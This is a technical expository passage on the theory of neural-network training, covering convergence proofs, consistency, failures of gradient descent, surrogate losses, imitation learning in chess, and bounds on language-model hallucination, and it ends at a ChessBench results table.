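The training loss of a neural network can have many valleys, so gradient descent might end in one that is far from the lowest. Around 2019, several groups proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent takes the training loss of sufficiently wide networks to zero. *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Adam for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Gao, 2026) extended the result to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that averages recent gradients and adapts the step size for each parameter.

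Gao's network has a single layer of m neurons whose outputs are added up with adjustable weights. For n training examples, an n-by-n matrix records how much a small training step on one example changes the prediction for each of the others. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of this matrix. If λ is above zero, the parameters can shift the n predictions in any combination, and the training loss L and its gradient ∇L satisfy

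‖∇L‖² ≥ 2λL

The gradient therefore cannot vanish while any training loss remains, so training cannot get stuck. Plain gradient descent with very small steps lowers L at the rate ‖∇L‖², which gives

L(t) ≤ L(0) e^(−2λt)

after training time t. Adam needs a longer argument because of its averaging, but Gao obtains the same kind of exponential decrease.

The matrix itself changes during training, and the argument would fail if λ fell to zero. Width prevents this. When many neurons share the work, each one has to move only by an amount of order 1/√m, so the matrix stays close to its starting value. Gao proves that a width of the order of

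(1/λ₀) log(n/δ) + (1/λ₀²) log(2/δ)

is enough, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average matrix at the random start and δ is the permitted probability of failure. λ₀ is positive whenever all the training inputs are different. It is small if two inputs nearly coincide, because every change to the parameters then moves both predictions almost equally. Crowded data therefore require a wider network.

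The answers in this theorem can be any numbers between −1 and 1, and the network fits them even if they are the results of coin flips. The theorem therefore rules out only the optimisation error. The risk on new cases can still be well above the Bayes risk, as with the nearest-neighbour rule.

### Networks that provably reach the Bayes risk

Drews and Kohler (2022) proved in *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate* that a deep network trained by gradient descent can be universally consistent. Their theorem covers predicting numbers with squared-error loss. The network is over-parametrised, meaning it has far more parameters than training examples.

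The network consists of a large number K of small networks that work in parallel and a final layer that adds up their outputs. The weights of this final layer start at zero, while all the others start at random values from a wide range. K must grow faster than nʳ, where n is the number of examples and r is the number of neurons per layer in each small network. r must be at least twice the number of inputs. The training steps are tiny, and their number is only slightly larger than 1 divided by the step size. Drews and Kohler also penalize large weights in the final layer and limit the size of the predictions.

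With these settings, the inner weights hardly change. Each small network keeps computing roughly the random function it started with, and training only changes how much each function contributes to the total. There are so many random functions that enough of them are useful by chance. Drews and Kohler call this "representation guessing", whereas in representation learning, training adapts the inner layers to the task.

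The guessing requires a very large network and many training steps. With five inputs, r is at least 10, so nʳ is at least 10³⁰ for only 1,000 examples. The number of training steps must exceed K to the power 3/2, which is 10⁴⁵ if K is 10³⁰. The theorem is a consistency result and does not prescribe these figures for any particular n, but nobody could build a network this large.

A follow-up, *Analysis of the expected L_2 error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (Drews and Kohler, 2023), removed the penalty and proved consistency for all distributions with bounded inputs. This proof also relies on representation guessing. The paper shows that if the answer changes gradually with the input, with a smoothness q between 1/2 and 1, the excess risk falls almost as fast as n^(−1/(1+d)), where d is the number of inputs. This is close to the best possible rate for q = 1/2 but not for smoother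 functions. For q = 1 and ten inputs, halving this bound takes about 2,000 times as much data, compared with 64 times at the best possible rate. Drews and Kohler suspect that the difference comes from their proof rather than the network.

The rate improves if the correct answer is a sum of functions that each depend on only a few inputs. When each function uses two inputs, halving the bound takes about eight times as much data, however many inputs there are in total. But the engineer has to build the network from parts that each take only two inputs, so the improvement comes from knowledge of the domain. Without such knowledge, the theorems guarantee no more than Stone's theorem does for nearest-neighbour averaging.

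Ko and Huo (2024), in *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, studied classifiers for yes-or-no questions. The classifiers minimise the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for counting errors, within a family of networks that grows with the data. These networks fit every training label, including the wrong ones, yet their risk converges to the Bayes risk. Researchers call this benign overfitting. Unlike the nearest-neighbour rule, a flexible network can follow the majority almost everywhere and deviate only in a narrow spike around each wrong label. If the spikes together cover a vanishing share of the inputs, they add almost nothing to the risk. However, Drews and Kohler cite a proof that, for numerical answers, no method that fits the training data exactly can be consistent for every distribution of inputs.

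Ko and Huo's theorem is about the network with the lowest training loss, but it doesn't show whether gradient descent finds that network. Consistency theorems for neural networks from the 1990s have the same gap. Holzmüller and Steinwart point out that finding the global minimum of the training loss can be NP-hard for a small network, so no known algorithm can do it in a reasonable time in all cases. The older theorems may therefore apply only to training methods that are impractical to run. However, a consistent method does not have to find the global minimum, so the hardness result alone does not show that practical training fails.

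### A network that can only draw two straight lines

Holzmüller and Steinwart proved such a failure for a simple network with one input x, one layer of m neurons and one output:

f(x) = c + Σ wᵢ φ(aᵢx + bᵢ)

Here φ is the ReLU or a similar function, the bᵢ are the biases, and the wᵢ are the output weights. Each neuron adds a line with a single kink at x = −bᵢ/aᵢ, and the graph of f is straight between kinks. The software libraries TensorFlow and Keras initialize all biases to zero by default, which puts every kink at x = 0. The graph therefore starts out straight on each side of zero, and the network can learn a curve only by moving kinks to where the data are.

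The following six examples show how this goes wrong.

| Input | −3 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

A network with six neurons can fit all six points exactly, so the lowest possible training loss is zero. But gradient descent begins by fitting one straight line to the three points on each side.

On the right, the best line is flat at zero because the three answers add up to zero, and so do the answers multiplied by their inputs: 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) + 3 × 1 = 0. The same holds on the left. Holzmüller and Steinwart define the loss as half the average squared error, which is (1 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 1)/12 = 1 when the network outputs zero everywhere.

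Training then stops making progress. As long as no kink has crossed a data point, the gradient for each neuron depends only on the sum of the errors on each side and the sum of the errors multiplied by the inputs on each side. Both sums are zero for a best-fitting line. Large errors remain at individual points, but they cancel out in the gradient, so training doesn't move the kinks outward.

The slopes adjust too quickly for the kinks to reach the examples before the lines settle. The output weights learn fast, but they start out small and multiply the gradients for aᵢ and bᵢ, so the kinks move slowly. In one of Holzmüller and Steinwart's runs, with 300 examples and 16 neurons, a good fit required kinks between 1.5 and 4 from zero. Training never moved a kink further than 0.2, and the nearest example was more than 0.5 away. As the network gets wider, each neuron moves even less, and the probability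 of getting stuck approaches one.

The same thing happens with random samples of growing size. The inconsistency theorem covers distributions in which inputs close to zero are rare, the best line on each side of zero passes through the origin, and the best predictor is not simply those two lines. If the width and the number of examples grow together, with the width growing more slowly, the probability that the network stays straight on both sides goes to one. Its excess risk then never approaches zero, no matter when the engineer stops training. The result extends to networks with many inputs if the data lie on a line through the origin. In experiments, the same problem occurred with stochastic gradient descent and with some data that did not lie on a line.

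These conditions are narrow, but an adversary can create them. If a one-dimensional training set has no input at exactly zero, adding three suitable points is enough.

Much of the problem comes from the starting point. With every kink at zero, the parameters can initially change only the slope and intercept of the predictions on each side. Because this allows only four independent changes, the eigenvalue λ from Gao's argument is zero for six examples. Gao's network starts with random biases, which avoids this. Holzmüller and Steinwart also recommend spreading the kinks at random and making the first layer learn faster. They add that the known convergence proof for networks with random kinks covers only the training loss, so it doesn't establish consistency.

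### Dead neurons

Random biases can also make a ReLU neuron's weighted sum negative for every possible input, so its output is always zero. Small changes to its weights and bias leave the output at zero, so the gradient for them is zero and training never changes them. Researchers call such a neuron dead or inactive.

Dead neurons are common at the start of training. For example, a neuron with weight w, bias b and a single input between 0 and 1 is dead if b and w + b are both negative. If w and b are drawn from the standard normal distribution, this happens with probability 3/8. A layer of 10 such neurons has a 79% chance of containing at least three dead ones. For a layer of 50, the chance of having fewer than three is about 3 in 100 million.

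*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) proved that three dead neurons in the first layer are enough to keep a network from reaching the global minimum, as long as the lowest reachable training loss is above zero. Such a network cannot fit the data as closely as the full network could. Under mild further conditions, the probability that training misses the global minimum therefore goes to one as the networks grow, at least exponentially fast in the width of the first layer and in the depth. The theorem holds for any step sizes and for standard stochastic gradient descent, Adam and seven related methods.

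This is consistent with Gao's theorem. When a network is wide enough to fit all the data exactly, the live neurons can do so on their own, and a few hundred dead ones make no difference. Do and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the network cannot reproduce everything in the data.

Missing the global minimum can also be harmless. In the one-input example, a single layer of 1,000 neurons has about 375 dead ones, so it behaves like a layer of 625. Its training loss cannot fall below the best value for 625 neurons, which may be only slightly higher than the best value for 1,000. The theorem does not give the size of this gap. Do and colleagues stress that training may still succeed by reaching a loss close to the minimum. They see the result as ruling out only the explanation that deep learning works because it finds global minima.

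In a sequel, *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) study the risk instead of the training loss. They prove that, for every fully connected network with the ReLU or a similar function, there is a positive probability that training does not converge to the lowest risk that any setting of the network's parameters could reach. The only substantial condition on the domain is that the average answer depends on the input.

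The proof uses networks in which a whole layer is dead, meaning that it passes on no information about the input. Such a network gives the same output for every input, and training cannot repair it. A later layer can die if all its weights and biases start out negative, because the ReLU neurons before it never output negative numbers. A layer of three neurons that follows another layer of three has 12 parameters, and the probability that all of them are negative is 1 in 4,096. For layers of ten neurons, the probability is about 1 in 10³³. These figures are lower bounds because a layer can also die in other ways, but they show how small a "positive probability" may be. Do and colleagues call this conclusion "rather weak". They prove that the probability of failure approaches one only for networks that are extremely deep relative to their width.

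### Parities: easy for algebra, hard for gradients

Dead neurons and stuck kinks are faults of particular networks, but on some tasks gradient training has trouble with every network, because the gradient contains almost no information about the correct answer.

The standard example is parity. Each input is a string of d random bits, and the answer is whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even. The learner is not given these positions. There is no noise, so the Bayes risk is zero.

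A few examples and some algebra solve the task. Suppose there are three bits, and the training data say that 110 is odd, 011 is odd and 111 is even. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be 1 for positions that count and 0 for the others. In arithmetic where only odd and even matter, so that 1 + 1 = 0, the examples become three equations:

- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the last gives s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so positions 1 and 3 count. The same procedure, called Gaussian elimination, works for any length. With 30 bits, 40 random examples identify the positions with probability above 99.9%.

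In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on this task with a randomly chosen secret set of positions. For inputs of d bits, their networks had one layer of 10d ReLU neurons, more than enough to represent any parity. Training became harder as d increased, and at around 30 bits accuracy did not rise above chance in any reasonable time.

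The reason is that any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are completely uncorrelated. A gradient measures how the correct answers correlate with the changes that the network could make to its output. There are 2ᵈ parities, and no possible change can correlate noticeably with more than a few of them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if the secret set is random, the variance of the gradient from one parity to another is at most

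G²/2ᵈ

where G measures how strongly the network's output reacts to its parameters. With 30 bits, the part of the gradient that depends on the secret set is typically no larger than G/32,768. With 100 bits it is about 10⁻¹⁵ times G, which is easily lost in rounding errors. The bound holds for every architecture, so a larger network would not solve the problem. In a model where each gradient has a tiny error, gradient methods fail unless the number of steps grows exponentially with d.

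Partly solving parity also doesn't improve predictions. A predictor that has identified 29 of the 30 relevant positions is still right only half of the time, the same as guessing. In many domains, a partial solution is more useful. In chess, for example, just counting the pieces predicts the winner better than chance.

More informative labels can make up for a weak gradient. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network several pictures at once, each showing a line. The correct answer depended on whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. When the network was trained only on this final answer, it learned more slowly as the number of pictures increased, and with enough pictures it made no progress even after 20,000 training steps. When it also received a label for the slope of each line, it got good results within 2,500 steps. The inputs had the same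 distribution in both cases.

### Is one particular parity hard?

The argument about gradients assumes a randomly chosen parity. It shows that for every training method, some parities are hard to learn, but it doesn't show that a particular parity, such as the parity of all d bits, is hard. A result about a particular parity must be restricted to a specific type of training, because a "method" that always outputs that parity would be right from the start.

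In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved a result of this kind for networks with one layer of ReLU neurons and initial weights drawn from a normal distribution. Training follows the exact gradient over the whole distribution, plus random noise at each step. The loss is the negative correlation between the network's output and the correct answer, so it is 0 for a network that always outputs zero and −1 for a perfect one. If the correct answer depends on k positions and k is large enough, then with very high probability the loss after training is still within e^(−k/18) of zero. This bound could fail only with an exponentially large number of steps or similarly extreme settings.

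The proof shows that, for random weights, the average squared correlation between the parity and a single neuron's on-off pattern is less than 6e^(−k/4). Some weights give a much higher correlation, such as equal weights on all relevant positions and zero elsewhere, but random starting weights are almost never close to them. The gradient is therefore negligible nearly everywhere, and training amounts to a random walk.

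The theorem's constants are too large for it to explain the failure at 30 bits. With a network just wide enough to represent the parity of all d bits, noise of unit variance and a million steps, the theorem applies only if d is at least about 2,200. The proof also depends on the unusual loss and the added noise. Shoshani and Shamir have a similar result for the more common squared loss, but only for a single neuron.

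A different initial network can remove this difficulty. Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that stochastic gradient descent, starting from a carefully constructed network, can learn every task that any efficient algorithm can learn, including parities, with almost the same accuracy. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The initial weights make the network simulate a computer that runs a learning algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, but they do not contain the answer. Each training step passes one new example to that algorithm.

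Whether training can learn parities efficiently depends on the batch size, the number of examples averaged in each step. A gradient from a single example contains the details of that example, and the simulated algorithm can use them. Averaging over a large batch leaves little more than the overall correlations, which are almost zero for parities. Abbe and Sandon proved that, with a little noise, training on large batches or on the full distribution can't learn random parities efficiently, whatever the starting point.

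No engineer would train a network this way, since running the algorithm directly would be simpler. But the theorem means that a claim such as "gradient training can't learn parities" is incomplete unless it specifies the starting point and the batch size.

### When examples from the same distribution are the wrong ones

For learners with limited computing time, the best training data don't always come from the distribution the system will face in use, as the common claim assumes they do. Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proved that an efficient learner can master some tasks with training data from a different distribution, but not with data from the test distribution. Earlier work had found that mismatched data can help a particular learning method. Pérez-Guijarro allows the best efficient method for each training distribution,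 so a poor choice of method can't explain the difference.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on them, though nobody has proved that they exist. They can be used to build a family of yes-or-no rules on strings of n bits, each with its own secret n-bit key. Anyone who knows the key can quickly compute the answer for any string. An efficient learner without the key can't tell the answers from coin flips, however many examples it has time to read.

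Pérez-Guijarro then changes the rule on n special inputs, the strings that represent 0 to n − 1. The answer to the first is the first bit of the key, the answer to the second is the second bit, and so on.

Suppose that n = 100 and that all 2¹⁰⁰ strings are equally likely in use. A training example drawn from this distribution has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻²⁹ of being a special input, so the learner will never see one and can do hardly better than guess. If the training data consist only of special inputs, each equally likely, the learner needs about 520 examples on average to see all 100. It can then read off the key and answer every question correctly, even though practically none of the strings it is given in use look like its training data.

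The limit on computing time is essential, because a learner with unlimited time could try all 2¹⁰⁰ keys and keep one that fits the data. About 1,400 examples from the test distribution would give it an error below 5% with 95% confidence, by the calculation for finite lists of rules. These examples are enough to determine a good rule, but no efficient algorithm can find one from them.

The construction is artificial because someone has to write the key into the labels of a few inputs that almost never occur. An earlier version in the same paper is even more artificial. It hides the necessary information in how often each training input appears, and there may be no efficient way to generate such data. Pérez-Guijarro acknowledges that the improved version depends on some examples being far more informative than others, and leaves open whether more natural tasks share this property.

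## Is the best predictor of the labels also the best at the task?

The best predictor of the labels is not always the best at the task. Even a system that reaches the Bayes risk can fall short at the task if its inputs omit information needed for the answer, its labels contain systematic errors, or its training loss differs from what people care about. More data of the same kind does not fix any of these problems.

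### Inputs that leave out the answer

Many language models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from only the two words before it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where such a model fails. "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" should continue with "his mind". The model predicts from only "out of" in both cases, so if the two sentences are equally common, it gets at least half of the continuations wrong, however much text it has trained on. A model that uses the whole sentence can get them all right.

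A robot can have the same problem when it copies a demonstrator that has better information than it does. In *DiscoDemo* (2026), a program that knows the exact state of a simulator generates the demonstrations, but the robot that learns from them gets only camera images and readings of its own position. Suppose the demonstrator reaches left or right depending on where an object lies, and the camera cannot see the object. The best imitator then reaches for the more common side every time. More demonstrations would not help, because the robot still could not see the object without an extra camera.

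### Labels with systematic errors

Random labelling errors, such as an annotator accidentally mislabelling 10% of cases, need not change which predictor is best, but systematic errors can.

Suppose 5% of X-rays show a faint fracture. Radiologists label 70% of these "normal", with no visible pattern in which ones they miss, and label all other X-rays correctly. The most probable label for a faint fracture is "normal", so the best predictor of the labels misses every faint fracture. Its output differs from the labels on 1.5% of X-rays, which is the Bayes risk. The output of a predictor that recognised every fracture would differ from them on 3.5%, so it would rank lower on a test that uses the radiologists' labels. The radiologists mislabel 3.5% of X-rays, and the best predictor of their labels mislabels 5%.

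More data can make a model repeat labelling errors more consistently. Suppose 70% of faint fractures are labelled as normal, and the nearest neighbours of a faint fracture are also faint fractures. A rule that copies one neighbour's label then misses 70% of faint fractures. A majority vote of 11 neighbours misses 92%, and a vote of 101 misses more than 99.99%.

Kalai and colleagues note that training text contains many factual errors and that language models reproduce some of them. Later stages of training reduce some of these errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

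### When a substitute loss gives the right answer

Engineers who want a model to give few wrong answers usually train it on a substitute loss that changes gradually, rather than on the number of wrong answers itself. A small change to the parameters usually leaves that number the same, so its gradient is zero. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) points out that minimising it can also be computationally hard.

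For a yes-or-no question, let y be 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The predictor outputs a score a, and the sign of the score is its answer. Two common substitutes are:

- the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−ya));
- the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − ya).

Write φ(a) for the substitute loss when the answer is "yes" and φ(−a) for the loss when it is "no". If "yes" has probability η at some input, the average loss there is

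ηφ(a) + (1 − η)φ(−a)

For η = 0.7, the logistic loss is lowest at a = log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. This score is positive, so the predictor outputs "yes", as the best classifier would.

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe worked out in 2006 when this happens in general. For every η except one half, a score with the wrong sign must have a strictly higher expected loss than the best score, a condition restated in *Non-asymptotic Excess Risk Bounds for Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). They called a loss that meets this condition classification-calibrated. According to *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2014), a convex loss meets it exactly when φ has a well-defined negative slope at zero.

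The theorem also bounds excess classification error using excess risk under the substitute loss. For the hinge loss, the excess error is at most the excess risk. For the logistic loss, it is at most the square root of twice the excess risk. An excess logistic risk of 0.005 therefore guarantees an error rate within ten percentage points of the Bayes risk, and an excess of zero guarantees the Bayes risk itself.

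### When a substitute loss gives the wrong answer

The loss max(0, −ya) resembles the hinge loss but fails the condition because its slope jumps from −1 to 0 at a = 0. A predictor can reach the lowest possible loss without learning anything, by outputting a score of zero for every input.

Questions with more than two answers need a separate analysis, and *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* (2014) extends the definition to them. For example, suppose three diseases have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for a patient, and an engineer trains one yes-or-no predictor per disease with the hinge loss. Each disease has a probability below 0.5, so all three predictors output −1, and the engineer can't tell from the scores which disease is most probable. With the logistic loss, the first disease would get the highest score.

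The guarantee also assumes that the predictor can give any score to any input. Suppose 60% of inputs are the number 1, with the answer "yes", and 40% are the number 10, with the answer "no". The score must be w times the input, and only w can be adjusted. A positive w predicts "yes" for every input and is wrong 40% of the time, while a negative w predicts "no" for every input and is wrong 60% of the time. Minimising the logistic loss selects a negative w, the worse classifier, because for any given w, a wrong score for the input 10 is ten times as large as one for the input 1.

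Sometimes the error rate is the wrong measure. Suppose a missed fraud costs a bank 50 times as much as a false alarm, and a payment has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Approving it gives the lower error rate, but the expected cost is 0.1 × 50 = 5 false alarms, compared with 0.9 for blocking it. The bank should block any payment whose probability of fraud exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. It can calculate this probability from an optimal logistic score, but an optimal hinge score shows only whether the probability is above or below one half.

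Squared-error loss can fail badly when two different actions are both good. If half of drivers swerve left around a fallen tree and half swerve right by the same amount, the best prediction under squared error is the average, which is to drive straight into the tree.

### Imitating experts, mistakes included

Models that imitate people usually avoid this averaging of actions by predicting a probability for each possible action. Let p(y) be the share of experts who choose action y in a given situation, and let q(y) be the probability that the model assigns to it. The usual training loss is −log q(y) for the action that the expert took. Its average is

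−Σ p(y) log q(y)

and it is lowest when q equals p. The optimum therefore includes the experts' mistakes. If 70% of chess players find the winning move in some position and 30% blunder, the best model assigns 30% to the blunder. If it assigned zero, its average loss would be infinite. The model normally has to estimate these shares from many games, because it sees only the chosen action each time, as *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) explains.

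The forum essay *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* uses this point to argue that imitation is a poor route to superhuman skill. A model trained on every recorded chess game would learn to play both well and badly, and would learn which openings were popular in which decade. To get its best moves, a user might have to tell it to play like the champion Magnus Carlsen. One commenter replied that models can also attempt problems themselves and train on the successful attempts, which goes beyond imitation.

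Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this ceiling in *Transcendence*. They assumed that every expert is equally likely to have labelled any given input, and that the model fits the data perfectly. If the model draws its actions from the learned probabilities, its expected score equals the experts' average, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. Imitators can do worse than this average because their errors build up over a sequence of actions.

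### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

The ceiling disappears if the model does not sample directly from the learned probabilities. Most language models have a setting called temperature, τ, which usually works by raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling the results to add up to one. If two moves have probabilities of 60% and 40%, τ = 1 leaves them unchanged, while τ = 0.1 raises the first to about 98%. When τ is near zero, the model almost always plays its most probable move.

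Zhang and colleagues trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human chess games from Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without access to the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

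At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, higher than any player in their data. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap. These ratings are still modest. The weakest Stockfish level in the test was rated about 1550, and networks trained on a chess engine's labels learn from a much stronger player.

Sampling at a low temperature works like a majority vote. The learned probability of a move is the average of the probabilities with which the individual players choose it, so the most probable move is the one with the most support. Suppose every player chooses the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. Always choosing the most probable move then gives the best move every time, even though each player finds it only 40% of the time.

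The vote fails when more players make the same mistake than find the best move. If 50% play the same tempting blunder and 40% play the best move, a low-temperature model always blunders and does worse than the players it copied. The best predictor of the radiologists' labels missed every faint fracture for the same reason.

Most of the gain in chess came from a few positions. For the model capped at 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated probability of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%.

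Zhang and colleagues attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In their explanation, a 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. The variety of moves did fall as the rating cap rose. But it was measured only in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games, and three models are little evidence for a general rule. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert.

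### Three ways to exceed the experts

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the conditions with simulated experts who wrote about a network of facts. The facts were fictional, so the language models could learn them only from the experts' texts.

Voting worked well when the experts' errors were independent, because the experts who were right gave the same answer while the wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to theirs.

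Real people often share misconceptions, but a model can still learn the right answer if they write mostly about what they know. Suppose 99 laypeople share a mistaken belief about a point of law, and one lawyer writes about it 200 times as often as each of them. About two thirds of the texts are then correct, so the most probable answer is correct too. In a second experiment, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mainly within their expertise.

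The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. For instance, the model might have to name the birthplace of a book's author when one expert knew who wrote the book and another knew where that author was born. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. When it wrote out the intermediate step, its accuracy rose above 60%.

Another method is to estimate each demonstrator's skill instead of weighting them all equally. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) found that when all the demonstrators had low skill, these estimates became less accurate as the number of demonstrators fell.

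### Why a well-fitted language model makes false statements

The blog essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* explains why training on text teaches a model to guess. Its example is the phrase "I went out with my friend Mr.", which gives no clue to the surname that comes next. When such a guess is plausible but false, researchers usually call it a hallucination.

Kalai and Vempala derived a lower bound on the frequency of hallucinations in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Kalai and colleagues later generalised it by showing that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Their argument assumes that all the training text is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts, E the set of plausible but false ones, and |V| and |E| their sizes. The model generates a text x with probability q(x).

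Now use the model as a judge of truth. It receives a valid text from the training distribution half of the time and a random text from E the other half. It accepts x as valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E|. If m is the judge's error rate, then the probability q(E) that the model generates a false text satisfies

q(E) ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and the total probability that the training distribution gives to them. The proof works by counting the judge's two kinds of mistakes.

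1. Suppose the judge accepts a share s of the false texts. The model generates each of them with a probability above 1/|E|, so together they have a probability of at least s.
2. Suppose the judge rejects a share r of the valid texts it receives. The model then generates rejected texts with a probability of at least r − δ. The valid ones among them account for at most |V|/|E|, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest are false.
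3. Adding the two gives q(E) ≥ s + r − |V|/|E| − δ. Half of the judge's texts are false and half are valid, so s + r = 2m.

Training tends to make δ small, because whenever δ is not zero, the model could lower its average loss by scaling the probabilities of all accepted texts slightly up or down. A model whose probabilities match the actual frequencies in this way is called calibrated, which is a different property from the calibration of a loss.

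The bound matters most for facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, no judge can tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next fact will be new. With N training examples, the birthday model of Kalai and colleagues gives, with a probability of at least 99%,

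q(E) ≥ (share of facts that appear once) − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of the training facts appear once and N is 100 million, the fraction of generated statements that are false is at least about 0.18 − δ. When N is 10,000, the third term alone is 0.90, so the bound is useless.

### Limits and criticism of the bound

The bound concerns finite data and does not apply to a model that has reached the Bayes risk. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perfect predictor trained on unlimited error-free text would generate no falsehoods. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything would also generate none, but it would predict text badly. The bound therefore covers base models, which have had only the first stage of training, and later stages can teach a model to abstain. Vempala said in an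 interview for IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations* that penalising "I don't know" less during the first stage might have other undesirable effects.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examined the assumptions of the original 2023 result. That result counts any statement that never occurs in the source of the training text as a hallucination, even if the statement is true. It also assumes that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can work out an unseen answer from a rule. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes that Kalai and Vempala themselves distinguished arbitrary facts from those that follow from rules.

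Without a further assumption, the original bound also weakens as the training set grows. If about one in 365 possible statements is true, the bound no longer rules anything out at around 364 training examples. Das and Srivastava removed this weakness by using the probability that a model generates any statement outside its training data, which they call innovation. In their setting, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, even if it is not calibrated.

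Giving up some calibration can reduce hallucinations. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns gave selected training examples more weight to make the model overconfident about well-supported facts, which reduced hallucinations by up to 40%.

Tests used after the first stage of training can also favour guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it answered more than three quarters of the questions wrongly. GPT-5-mini abstained more often and made far fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rules in the question. In one test, they told four leading models of 2025 that declining to answer would earn 75% of the credit for a right answer. All four scored below 75% overall, so they would have scored higher by declining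 every question.

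## How close has training on one domain come to the best possible performance?

In chess, networks that learn from an engine's labels now solve nearly as many puzzles as the engine, but they are still clearly weaker players. For language, nobody can directly measure the gap to the best possible performance because the Bayes risk of text is unknown. Researchers estimate that risk by extrapolating a fitted curve.

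Chess is a good test because researchers can enter a network and the teacher it learned from in the same tournament. The networks compared here learned from strong engines, unlike the chess models that outplayed the people in their data.

### ChessBench

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built the ChessBench dataset from 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, the chess engine Stockfish 16 searched possible continuations for 50 milliseconds and scored the move in hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula converted each score into an estimated probability of winning, which is about 59% for an advantage of one pawn. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves, and the searches would have taken 24 years if run one after another.

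Ruoss and colleagues then trained transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict the label from the position and the move. They divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, and the network assigns a probability to each bin. To play, it calculates the expected win probability for every legal move and picks the move with the highest. It does not search further ahead.

The test positions came from games played one month after the training games, so the two distributions were almost the same. About 15% of the test positions also occurred in the training data, mostly from openings. In a separate test of 10,000 puzzles, only 1.3% started from a training position, so memorisation can't explain the results on them. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was correct.

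| Player | Searches ahead | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million parameters | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
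| Stockfish, 50 ms per move (made the labels) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

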